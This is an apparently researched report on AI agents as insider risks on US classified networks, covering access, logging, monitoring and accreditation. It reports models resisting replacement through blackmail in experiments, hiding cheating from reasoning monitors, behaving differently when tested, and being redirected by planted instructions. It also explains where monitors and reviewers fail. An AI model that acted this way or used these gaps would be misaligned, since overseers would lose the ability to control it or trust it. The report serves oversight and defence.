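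Monitoring also failed to stop Snowden. He copied files with two ordinary download tools that NSA provided for administrators, and the traffic raised no alarm because his job involved moving large numbers of files. When a colleague asked why Snowden's network drive was unusually full, he gave an explanation that fitted his work. He also persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials, which gave him access to files that his own account could not open.

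NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with 40 security projects. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of them in 2016 and found that NSA had carried out two, partly carried out two and failed to carry out the other three effectively. NSA had not reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully installed the technology to monitor them. It had two-person control over server rooms, but the auditors found unlocked racks inside them at three sites. Motherboard pointed out the more basic failure that NSA had no reliable list of its privileged users when Snowden left.

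The programme was a decade old when Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord in 2022. He maintained systems connected to JWICS, the Top Secret network, and could read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions when members of his unit noticed suspicious behaviour. In one case, they saw him copying from intelligence products onto a sticky note and told him to shred it, but nobody read the note or checked that he had destroyed it. Three people in the unit deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, some of them fearing that the officials would "overreact".

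Teixeira's colleagues also assumed that anyone with a clearance and a JWICS account was allowed to read anything they found there. On night shifts he could print documents unsupervised. His background check had turned up negative information that did not bar him from a clearance, but nobody passed it to his unit. After the report, the Air National Guard took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

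Snowden and Teixeira were both IT staff whose accounts gave them access to documents they had no need to read. An agent that works through a shared service account has the same excess access from the start.

### A counterpart for each measure

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that the government should extend its insider programme to models. The memo notes that most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", and concludes that a model could be a greater risk than an employee because no programme covers it. The table below pairs each measure for people with its nearest equivalent for a model.

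| Measure for people | Counterpart for a model | Does it exist? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | A record of the training data, the weights and everyone who changed them | In part: a signature identifies the file, but customers rarely see its training history | A complete record can still miss a backdoor |
| Adjudicative guidelines | An agreed list of behaviours that disqualify a model | Pistillo and colleagues propose one | Nobody has agreed on thresholds, and a model may behave better in tests |
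| Need-to-know | Access limited to what the user may see and the task requires | Yes, but a shared account defeats it | It is hard to predict which files a task will require |
| Two-person control | A person or separate program that approves risky actions | Yes, in research systems and some products | Reviewers tire, and a second copy of the model may share its faults |
| Continuous vetting | New tests after each change to the model, its tools or its instructions | The tests exist, but no public scheme matches the one for people | A clean result says little about a rare trigger |
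| User activity monitoring | Live checks on the agent's tool calls | Yes | Harmful actions can look like ordinary work |
| Training, signed agreements and the threat of prison | Safety training and standing instructions | Yes, except for the threat | Training can fail in new situations, and nothing deters a model as prison deters a person |

The comparison with human insiders works best for access. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all began with permissions their employers had given them, and an AI agent that leaks or destroys files usually begins with permissions it was given. A firewall around the network does not stop either kind of insider. Restricting what an account can reach limits the damage that a disloyal employee, a careless one or an AI agent can do with it.

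*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns about systems that check permissions only when an agent starts. An attacker can then exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Teixeira's unit made a similar mistake when it kept relying on his clearance alone to decide what he could read.

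### Where the comparison breaks down

Vetting looks for reasons a person might betray a secret, such as debt, resentment or a relative whom a foreign government could threaten. As Lawfare points out, AI models do not betray their users for money, ideology, coercion or ego. That removes some routes to recruitment, but also the warning signs investigators look for. Punishment cannot deter a model either. Courts sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, most of which Obama later commuted, and Teixeira to 15. An agency can delete a model, but there is no good evidence that the prospect makes a model more careful. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, a threat of replacement helped provoke the misconduct.

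Copies of one model also fail together in a way that employees do not. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks independently has one chance in 1,000 of leaking a secret this year. On average one will leak, and the chance of five or more leaks is below half a per cent. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model have one chance in 1,000 of sharing a fault that makes them all leak. The average is still one leak a year, but most likely none leak, and otherwise all 1,000 do. Monitoring that compares each account with its peers could miss the fault, because every copy would behave the same way.

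Shared faults weaken two-person control too. If each of two reviewers wrongly approves a harmful action with probability p, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both approve it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two reviewers each fail in 1 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail about once in 200. A second copy of the same model, reading the same document, is likely to fail in many of the same cases, so it is a poor substitute for a second person or a different kind of check.

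Agents act so quickly that reviewing everything they do would take a large staff. If an office runs 50 agents and each acts once every ten seconds, they take 18,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the office would need 150 reviewers. In practice, people can approve only a few kinds of action in advance, and software has to monitor the rest.

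A paragraph in an imported document can redirect an AI agent within seconds, whereas a foreign intelligence service may spend months cultivating a human recruit. The agent's previous good record offers little reassurance. An employee can also be deceived, but is unlikely to start deleting files because a captured letter contains an order to do so.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* nevertheless calls the human analogy "precise" for one kind of model. Some human insiders pass every audit because they sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and training could leave a model with a similar flaw. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such a model, so security must rely on continuous monitoring instead. The conclusion about testing is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat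 as a model that behaves correctly when tested. But the survey also describes the model as behaving correctly when monitored, so monitoring would fail too unless the model could not tell when it was being monitored. Less subtle faults can be detected: Teixeira's colleagues caught him four times, and both tests and monitoring have caught agents.

### What an agency can do to a model but not to a person

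Testers can run experiments on a model that they cannot run on a person. NSA gave Snowden a polygraph examination before his move to Hawaii, which was inconclusive, and he passed the next one. A person remembers the first examination while sitting the second, but testers can put a question to a fresh copy of a model 10,000 times, changing one word each time. They can also replay an incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after Mythos 5 attacked real systems, whereas investigators cannot rerun Snowden's case to find out which warning would have stopped him. The main limitation is that a model may recognise a test, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation.

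After an incident, an administrator can restore the agent to an earlier state, including its files and memory. This removes any instruction an attacker has planted since then, but it also brings back any fault that was already in the weights. It cannot retrieve a secret that has reached the wrong person.

An agency can also prevent an AI agent from keeping memory between tasks. An analyst who moves to another office still remembers years of secrets, and the agency can only ask the analyst not to reveal them. An AI agent without stored notes loses everything in its context window when the task ends, so it retains secrets only if developers have trained them into its weights. However, the agent must then reread the files for each task and cannot learn from its earlier mistakes.

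### Should an agent have a clearance?

Copies of a model fail very differently from people, and text can easily redirect them, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. Their proposals do not depend on that claim. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it throughout its service, and decide in advance which behaviour will end its access. They concede that misconduct in artificial experiments does not show that a deployed model will misbehave. Army Cyber Command's commander says it already takes a similar approach, treating each agent like a human operator with limited permissions.

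The rules for human insiders fit models awkwardly when it comes to whistleblowing. Executive Order 13587 bars insider programmes from trying to deter disclosures that the law protects, such as a proper complaint to an inspector general, but it refers to disclosures by "Government employees or contractors". Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing among the ways a model could leak information. If an agent found evidence of a crime and sent it to an inspector general without its user's knowledge, the order would not protect the agent, and it is unclear who should decide whether the message was a breach.

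A more modest proposal is to give each agent an identity, meaning its own account and cryptographic credentials, so that a file server can distinguish an analyst from her agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list unsolved problems, including whether an identity should last or expire with each task, how to grant the least necessary access when nobody can predict what an agent will need, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that combines several sources. The draft concerns ordinary organisations, not classified networks. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, so interest is wide, but the standard is not yet settled.

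An identity shows which agent acted, while a clearance is a judgement that its holder deserves trust. It is hard to say what a model's clearance would attach to, because new weights, a changed instruction or an extra tool can all alter an agent's behaviour and so put that judgement in doubt. Agencies also accept one another's clearances, which is how Snowden moved from the CIA to NSA on the basis of a database check. A model cleared for one enclave might enter another just as easily, even though the tools and secrets there are different. Staff who heard that an agent was "cleared for Top Secret" might repeat the mistake of Teixeira's unit and let it read everything at that level.

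Treating the agent as untrusted software avoids these problems because nobody has to ask whether it is loyal. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and recommends managing them within existing cyber security frameworks. It adds that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. On this view, talk of insiders encourages officials to look for motives when they should be removing permissions. This fits Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about describing models in human terms. The weakness of this view is that agents, unlike ordinary software, can reinterpret a task halfway through, and the guidance itself warns that they may mislead users or conceal weaknesses they discover. The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped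 write it in the same month that the Pentagon announced its agreements to put AI on classified networks, where hardly any task is non-sensitive.

A third view places responsibility on the person who uses the agent or orders its use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons reflects this view by requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Human insider cases also offer a precedent. One of the colleagues who gave Snowden credentials lost their clearance, and the Air National Guard punished people who had failed to supervise Teixeira. Users who know they will be held responsible for an agent's actions have a reason to check them.

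Holding a user responsible is fair only if she could have prevented the harm. If an analyst asks for a summary and a hidden instruction makes her agent delete a folder, she may have done nothing wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who take the blame for machines they barely control "moral crumple zones". Long chains of agents also make it hard to identify the right person. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* raises the case of an agent that delegates to other agents, so that a service at the end of the chain cannot verify that an accountable human started it.

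In practice all three camps can support the same basic measures:

- a separate identity for each agent, linked to the person it is working for
- no more access than the task requires, checked at every request
- human approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, for which Cybersecurity Dive quotes the examples of system resets and deleting critical records
- live monitoring, with records that the agent cannot alter
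- a quick way to withdraw the agent's access

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended much of this list again in July. The main disagreement is over whether an agent can earn more freedom through good behaviour. Army Cyber Command plans to loosen its guardrails as its agents improve, which resembles a probation period for a new recruit. Someone who sees the agent as untrusted software would object that a year of good behaviour is weak evidence of how the agent would act if someone activated a hidden trigger. They would loosen a limit only after showing that the agent could do no serious harm without it.

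### A human insider with a capable agent

A disloyal employee with an honest agent may be more dangerous than a faulty agent alone. Snowden could copy 1.5 million documents but could not have read them all. Reading them at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. A hundred agents that each spent ten seconds on a document could sort the whole collection in about 42 hours and pick out the reports that a foreign buyer wanted most.

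An employee using an agent could take much less material out of the building. Teixeira began by posting rewritten paragraphs of text, and only later photographed documents. An agent could condense thousands of reports into a few pages that a person could memorise or copy by hand, so controls on discs and bulk transfers would not detect the leak. Teixeira also attracted attention because colleagues saw intelligence products on his screen, whereas someone who asks an approved agent for a summary looks like everyone else in the office.

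An insider can use an agent with wide permissions in place of an accomplice. Snowden had to talk colleagues into giving him their credentials, but an agent running on a shared service account may open the same files for anyone who can type a request. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and, in the same sentence, to tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to, even though the insider's does not.

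Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. A clerk without an administrator's expertise could attempt a break-in using a model like those that beat the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, if the model was available inside the network and could run code.

Making the agent work under the user's own account closes the easiest of these routes. Monitoring would also have to count everything the agent reads for a person as that person's reading, or an employee could avoid setting off alarms by having the agent open every file. Agents do give investigators a plain-language record of what the employee asked for, which they lacked in the Snowden case. But a request for the names of every source in a foreign shipyard could come from a spy or from the analyst responsible for protecting those sources. Somebody has to compare the request with the person's assigned work to tell which, and Teixeira's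 supervisors failed to follow through on that check even after ordering him to stop.

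## What has to be logged, and who can read the logs?

Nobody can compare a request with a person's assigned work unless the network has kept the request. US rules require classified networks to record in detail what people do on them, but the published ones don't list what a record of an AI agent's work must contain. No government has published such a record from a classified network, so the best guide to what it should contain comes from incidents and experiments outside classified networks.

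### The rules, and which still apply

Classified networks are legally classed as national security systems, which are exempt from many rules for federal computers. They use the same catalogue of security controls as civilian agencies, SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy for these systems, guides agencies in choosing controls from the catalogue. The catalogue's audit controls require each log entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the people or programs involved.

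Intelligence agencies have a more detailed standard, ICS 500-27, set out in *Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2011). Systems must record logons, printing, imports, exports, the use of administrator privileges and every attempt to open, change or delete a file. They must also be able to capture keystrokes, screens and the full content of emails and chats. Each agency must review the records at least weekly.

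A 2014 directive called CNSSD 504 governs the user activity monitoring (UAM) that insider threat programmes rely on. The National Insider Threat Task Force bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) quotes the directive's definition, which covers the activities of "an individual, at any time, on any device". Agencies must be able to attribute whatever they collect to a specific user. A Nextgov opinion article, *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), notes that the directive recommends analysing the data for signs of a threat but does not require it.

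In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had missed the deadline for advanced logging in M-21-31, the federal logging memorandum of 2021. The White House budget office rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) criticises it for making agencies keep vast amounts of data without clear use. The replacement, M-26-14, exempts national security systems. It discusses AI as a tool for attackers and log analysts, but gives no instructions for logging what an AI system does.

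| Rule | Does it cover classified networks? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 audit controls | Yes | In force |
| ICS 500-27 | Yes, on intelligence agencies' systems | Probably in force, but without recent public confirmation |
| CNSSD 504 | Yes | In force, in a later version that is not public |
| CNSSI 1015, on managing audit data across an organisation | Yes | In force |
| M-21-31 | No longer relevant | Rescinded in May 2026 |
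| M-26-14 | No | In force for other federal systems |

Most of these entries rely on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a list of current policies from a Pentagon-sponsored information centre. The chart included SP 800-53, CNSSD 504 and CNSSI 1015 in November 2025, and CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* shows no change to them up to 3 August 2026. The latest version of CNSSD 504 that NITTF lists dates from September 2016 and adds controls on privileged users. The main evidence that ICS 500-27 is still in use is ODNI's *Enterprise Audit*, an undated web page that links the standard to the agencies' format for exchanging audit records.

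### What an ordinary entry leaves out

Suppose that Ana, the analyst without access to the Lantern compartment, has learned about the faulty submarine pumps. A log that meets the rules might show that at 9.14 the office's shared service account opened a Lantern report. The entry includes a time, an actor, a file and an outcome. But three people use that account, and the entry does not show which of them made the request that led to the search, or whether anyone asked for the report at all. A hidden instruction in another document could have made the agent open it.

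ICS 500-27 does take account of programs that work for people, since it mentions "processes acting on behalf of a user". But monitoring Ana's computer would capture only her question and the answer on her screen, and not the agent's 50 searches in between, because the agent runs on a server and has no keyboard or screen to monitor.

Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, proposes in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that systems record who asked what, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. Those records would be enough to answer many questions about a chatbot, but investigating an agent also requires a record of its actions.

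| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the weights and of any adapter | Which version acted, and whether it has a known fault |
| The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions | Whether someone had altered the agent's instructions |
| The original request and the human behind it, even if one agent passed the task to another | Whether Ana asked for the secret |
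| Every document, search result and memory note that entered the model's context, with its version | Whether a planted instruction or one of Ben's notes reached the model |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, the account used and the result | What the agent did, including anything its summary omitted |
| Filter results and human approvals, with the exact content approved | Who or what let an action through |
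| The sampling settings, which control how much chance affects each word, and the software versions | How closely a second run can match the first |
| The model's written reasoning | Possible reasons for what it did |

The log should include the exact arguments of each tool call, because two calls to the same tool can have very different effects. "Copied files" could mean that the agent copied a draft to Ana's folder or copied every Lantern report to a place where the whole office could read it. The log should also include the approved content, because a file name alone wouldn't show that an agent had replaced the file after approval, as in Jing's early tests.

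The controlling program should write the log, to storage that the agent's account cannot change. Otherwise an agent told to tidy up could delete the evidence, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example. A hash chain can then reveal tampering by people. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, each entry gets the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Because each value depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later value. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so another office should regularly receive a copy of the latest value.

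Sites can do this now, because SP 800-53 lets an organisation specify extra information for its logs, but a site that leaves the extra fields out breaks no published rule. NIST is writing versions of its controls for AI, which the government now calls "Super Intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists the versions for single agents and groups of agents only as proposals. So far, NIST has published only an outline for predictive AI.

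### Reconstructing a run is easier than repeating it

An investigator with the full record can read each step the agent took, but reproducing the run is harder. The model may choose different words even with the same settings, partly because small differences in the server's arithmetic can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. One different word can lead to a different search, and after 20 steps the second run may have little in common with the first.

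The model's surroundings will also have changed by the time anyone investigates. Users have edited files, the search index has new entries, and another agent may have moved a folder. Investigators can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded tool results back to the model instead of calling the tools again. This works until the model makes a call it did not make the first time, because that call has no recorded result. Somebody then has to invent a result or have another model simulate one, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident.

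A replay also needs the same weights, which the hash in the log identifies but does not contain. A site that destroys an old model to protect the developer's property can no longer test how that model behaved, so it should finish any open investigations before destroying the weights. Claude's removal from the Pentagon's classified networks raises this problem, and no public document shows whether the Pentagon has kept copies for later inquiries.

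Inexact replays can still be useful. If an agent leaks a secret in 40 of 100 replays and in none after investigators remove one document, the document probably helped cause the leak. This does not prove that the document caused the original leak, which might have happened anyway.

### Can investigators believe a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often useful evidence of their motives. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested ways to catch a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the main kinds of cheating, while one that had access only to its actions and answers caught 60 per cent.

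The reasoning can also omit what influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In the shipyard office, a planted sentence could likewise change an agent's conclusion without appearing in its reasoning. An investigator would find the sentence only by checking what the agent had read.

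Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to its intentions. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A government buyer therefore has reason to ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model based on how its reasoning looked to a monitor.

In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident in 2026, stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. Investigators should therefore use the tool-call logs to establish what happened and treat the model's written reasoning as a clue to what it considered.

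Some developers show commercial customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a site should make sure it logs the original reasoning. Asking the agent for an explanation afterwards is a poor substitute, because a fresh copy has no memory of the earlier run and can only interpret the same record the investigator has.

### 894 million tokens a day

The best public figure for how much military agents produce comes from the 2026 air war against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. At a conference on 7 May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven and then said the department had seen "894 million tokens per day in agentic workflows", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

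Stanley did not say which networks the figure covered. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a spokesperson said Maven's use had grown in a month by 89 per cent on the classified side and 38 per cent on the unclassified side. The operation clearly involved both, but the Pentagon has not published how the tokens were split between them. A week after the speech, Stanley told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that daily AI data consumption had risen eight-fold, but did not give a token count or name a network.

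At about three-quarters of a word per token, 894 million tokens are some 670 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,600 eight-hour working days to read one day's text. The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven's total use once reached about 20 billion tokens in a day, which would take 125,000 working days to read.

These figures may overstate the work, because an agent's server usually processes the whole conversation again at each step, so the same document can be counted many times. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the server processes 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. If Stanley's count included repeats in the same proportion, the new text would take about 530 working days to read, which is still far more than any review team could manage.

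Storing the text is comparatively easy. At four bytes per token, even the peak day would fill only 80 gigabytes, and a year of such days would fill about 29 terabytes. Images and video would need far more space.

Software can check every log entry for some faults without judging what a document means. It can compare the weight hash with the register, verify that the person behind a request had access to each file, and confirm that the approved content was the content used. It can also add what an agent read to its user's total. Simple signals can be effective, as when the AI Security Institute discovered its July incident through unusual data transfers.

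An AI reviewer can read the text itself and flag suspicious sessions. If it flagged 1 per cent of Stanley's daily volume, people would have 56 working days of reading each day instead of 5,600. But the reviewer would have to process the whole volume, and Stanley described computing power as the Pentagon's bottleneck. A reviewer based on the model it is checking might also follow the same hostile instructions.

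Even a large automated search can miss a case, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins did. On classified networks, identifying some cases also requires facts that aren't in the log. Software cannot determine whether Ana needed a list of a shipyard's suppliers unless it has an accurate record of her current assignment. A reviewer has to know the subject to notice that a report understates a threat.

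Log review can also come too late. The weekly review in ICS 500-27 might catch a clerk who copies a few files each night, but an AI agent could finish copying an archive minutes after one review, and no one would see the evidence until the next. Only checks that run before each action can prevent this. Reviewers can use the log afterward to work out what happened.

### A log as secret as everything the agent read

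ODNI requires agencies to mark and handle audit data at the appropriate classification. A log that includes what the shared agent read would carry both the Harbour and Lantern labels, so only Carla, the supervisor, could read all of it. A security officer investigating Ana would first need access to both compartments.

A foreign intelligence service with limited time might learn more by stealing a complete log than by stealing the document archive. The log would contain the most useful documents, sorted by subject, alongside the analysts' questions. The questions alone would show what a government wants to know and has not yet found out.

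The people who run the monitoring are insiders too. In May 2025 US prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. He allegedly copied intelligence by hand over several days, which avoids the alarms on printers and drives. ICS 500-27 addresses this risk by requiring agencies to monitor the staff who handle audit data and to record each time someone opens that data.

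A site could split its logs into two parts. The first would hold times, hashes, tool names and file identifiers, and automatic checks could run on it. The second would hold the text, encrypted with a separate key for each compartment, and two officers would have to agree before anyone opened it. The first part would still be classified, because even file identifiers can reveal a secret. An investigator without the key to a compartment might also fail to recognise a leak from it.

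Deleting old logs reduces what a thief can take but may destroy evidence. Anthropic took six months to discover the first break-in by its models, and a backdoor could stay hidden for longer. Under M-26-14, civilian agencies should keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Investigators of a similar break-in at one of these agencies would therefore have had to retrieve the earliest entries from slower storage.

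### How could a developer learn of a fault?

M-26-14 requires civilian agencies to give logs to the FBI and the government's cyber security agency, CISA, when they suspect a break-in. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it does not impose this duty on classified networks. In January 2022, President Biden separately ordered agencies to report cyber incidents on these systems to the National Security Agency. But if an agent uses its own account to give Ana a detail she should not have, that might not count as an incident.

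The people who trained the model do not get the facts under either arrangement. Anthropic says it cannot see what users of its classified models type, and OpenAI relies on cleared staff. Outside researchers normally see nothing. A fault that appears only on a classified network can therefore stay in the next version, including the public one.

The developer's cleared employees are the quickest route because they can read the original record and understand the model. They still need permission for each compartment, and they are not allowed to describe what they read to uncleared colleagues, who probably do most of the training. At best, they can reproduce the fault inside the enclave with invented documents. If a made-up report about a bakery triggers the same behaviour as the Lantern report, the made-up one might be safe to release.

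Such a substitute could be the core of a sanitised incident report, which would cross to the low side after a classification review. Removing names and subjects may also remove whatever caused the fault, so somebody has to check that the sanitised example still reproduces it. A report can also mislead by omission, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed, and a government agency would have its own reasons to leave out embarrassing cases.

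The agency might also want to keep the fault secret to use it. A planted sentence that takes control of an American AI agent could work on a foreign ministry's agent if both use the same model. US agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in ordinary software or keep it for their own operations. No public document shows whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models.

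Inspectors general can look for what an agency leaves out. US law gives them access to their agency's records, but the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves intelligence or operational plans and must then explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general's 2016 audit of the National Security Agency's reforms after Snowden showed that this access can be useful. The public saw only a redacted version, in 2017, after *The New York Times* sued for it. Inspectors general also have limited independence. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

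Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and change the law, but they need to know what to ask. Stanley's written statement to the House subcommittee gives the numbers of Maven users and targets struck but describes no errors by an AI system. A committee could require a yearly count of agents' unauthorised actions, sorted by type and by whether software or a person detected them. Most of that count could probably be published without revealing secrets, and it would give outside researchers their first measure of how agents behave on these networks.

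## Can existing accreditation approve an agent that does not act the same way twice?

An agent needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it can run on a US classified network, and no government has published one for such an agent. The evidence on whether the process can work for these agents comes from the rules, accounts from people who have taken other software through it, and experiments on models outside these networks.

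### Seven steps to a signature

A system gets an ATO through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a process for choosing, testing and monitoring security controls. NIST wrote it for the whole government, and other rules adapt it for classified information. The Pentagon's instruction DoDI 8510.01 applies it to military systems, CNSSI 1253 guides the choice of controls for national security systems, and Intelligence Community Directive 503 covers the intelligence agencies' systems.

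Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows an invented drone programme through the steps, which run from 0 to 6. The analyst's agent would take the same path:

- Step 0, prepare: the office finds an authorising official, a senior leader with the power to accept the risk, and learns what that official expects.
- Step 1, categorise: the office rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. CNSSI 1253 keeps the three ratings separate, while civilian agencies apply the highest to the whole system. Ana's agent might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, because she can do the work by hand.
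- Step 2, select: the office picks the controls that apply from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.
- Step 3, implement: engineers put the controls in place and upload evidence, such as scan results and access policies.
- Step 4, assess: an assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks that the system matches its description.
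- Step 5, authorise: the official weighs the findings and signs an ATO, signs one with conditions, permits testing only, or refuses. An ATO can last up to three years.
- Step 6, monitor: the office tracks changes and reports on the controls for as long as the system runs.

The official approves the software for a particular mission, together with its users and their procedures. An ATO for the cloud that hosts ChatGPT on a Secret network therefore does not automatically cover Ana's agent. The agent can inherit many controls from the approved platform, since such a platform can satisfy more than 80 per cent of those required for an application designed to run on it. But the controls for the agent's tools, account and instructions would probably have to be met separately.

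If Ana's office belongs to the military, it may need two signatures. Raw intelligence usually counts as Sensitive Compartmented Information, and the recruited shipyard manager's reports probably would too. Pentagon officials cannot authorise a system to process such information unless the intelligence community has also given them that power.

Carroll looked for government figures on how long an ATO takes and found none. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded timelines of up to 36 months.

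### Where the agent stops matching its paperwork

The evidence an office uploads describes a system that stays much the same, with a fixed boundary, known data flows, repeatable tests and controlled change. Ana's agent makes all four of these assumptions harder to rely on.

The accreditation boundary covers a list of machines and programs. When Ana asks whether the shipyard's deliveries have changed, her agent writes a script to compare the dates and runs it. That script was not on the assessor's list, and the one the agent writes tomorrow will be different. If her agent can pass work to a colleague's agent, the boundary must also include whatever that agent can reach.

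A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must review such code for security flaws before integrating it into a codebase. This works for programmers, but an agent's script may run once and disappear without being added to a codebase.

A data-flow diagram might show reports moving from the archive to the search tool, then to the agent and a colleague's inbox. It can show every open path but not what will travel along each one, because the agent selects the content as it works. The agent could use the path to the inbox to send a harmless meeting time or a dangerous mention of the submarine pumps.

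Ordinary controls give repeatable results. If an assessor tests whether an account without access to a compartment can open a file in it, the result will be the same each time. An agent may leave a classification marking out of one summary and include it in the next, so a single faulty summary doesn't show whether the fault will occur every second time or once in 10,000.

Change control requires the office to tell the authorising official about significant changes, but Carroll points out that the rules don't define "significant" precisely. An administrator can alter the agent's behaviour by editing one sentence of its instructions. A new report in the archive can also alter it, although the office would normally count adding a report as ordinary use, not as a change to the system.

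Many assessors also lack the knowledge to spot these problems. According to Carroll, they routinely ask cloud projects for irrelevant documents about physical hardware. In her invented case, an assessor with no AI experience has a week or two and asks for some documents that nobody can produce because of how the model works. She calls the result "compliance theater", in which checklists are completed but the real risks go unexamined. Her evidence is qualitative and covers military software in general, so it shows a plausible weakness but not how often assessors misjudge AI systems.

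In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that the Pentagon planned to make AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff. But a general course on AI would not necessarily teach an assessor how to test an agent.

### Three reasons for getting different answers

People use "non-determinism" for several effects that have different remedies. The most familiar is random sampling. A model gives every possible next word fragment i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

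pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

It then draws a fragment at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature. If only two fragments are possible and their scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time at 0.1. An administrator can switch this variation off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the fragment with the highest score.

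Even then, the numerical results can vary. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the sum back to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A shared server groups several users' requests, and the size of the group can affect the order in which its chips add. Requests from Ana's colleagues can therefore slightly change the scores behind her answer.

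In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the server's calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran noticeably slower. Jing's tests of three newer models also suggest that sampling isn't the only cause of variation, because five answers at temperature zero often disagreed.

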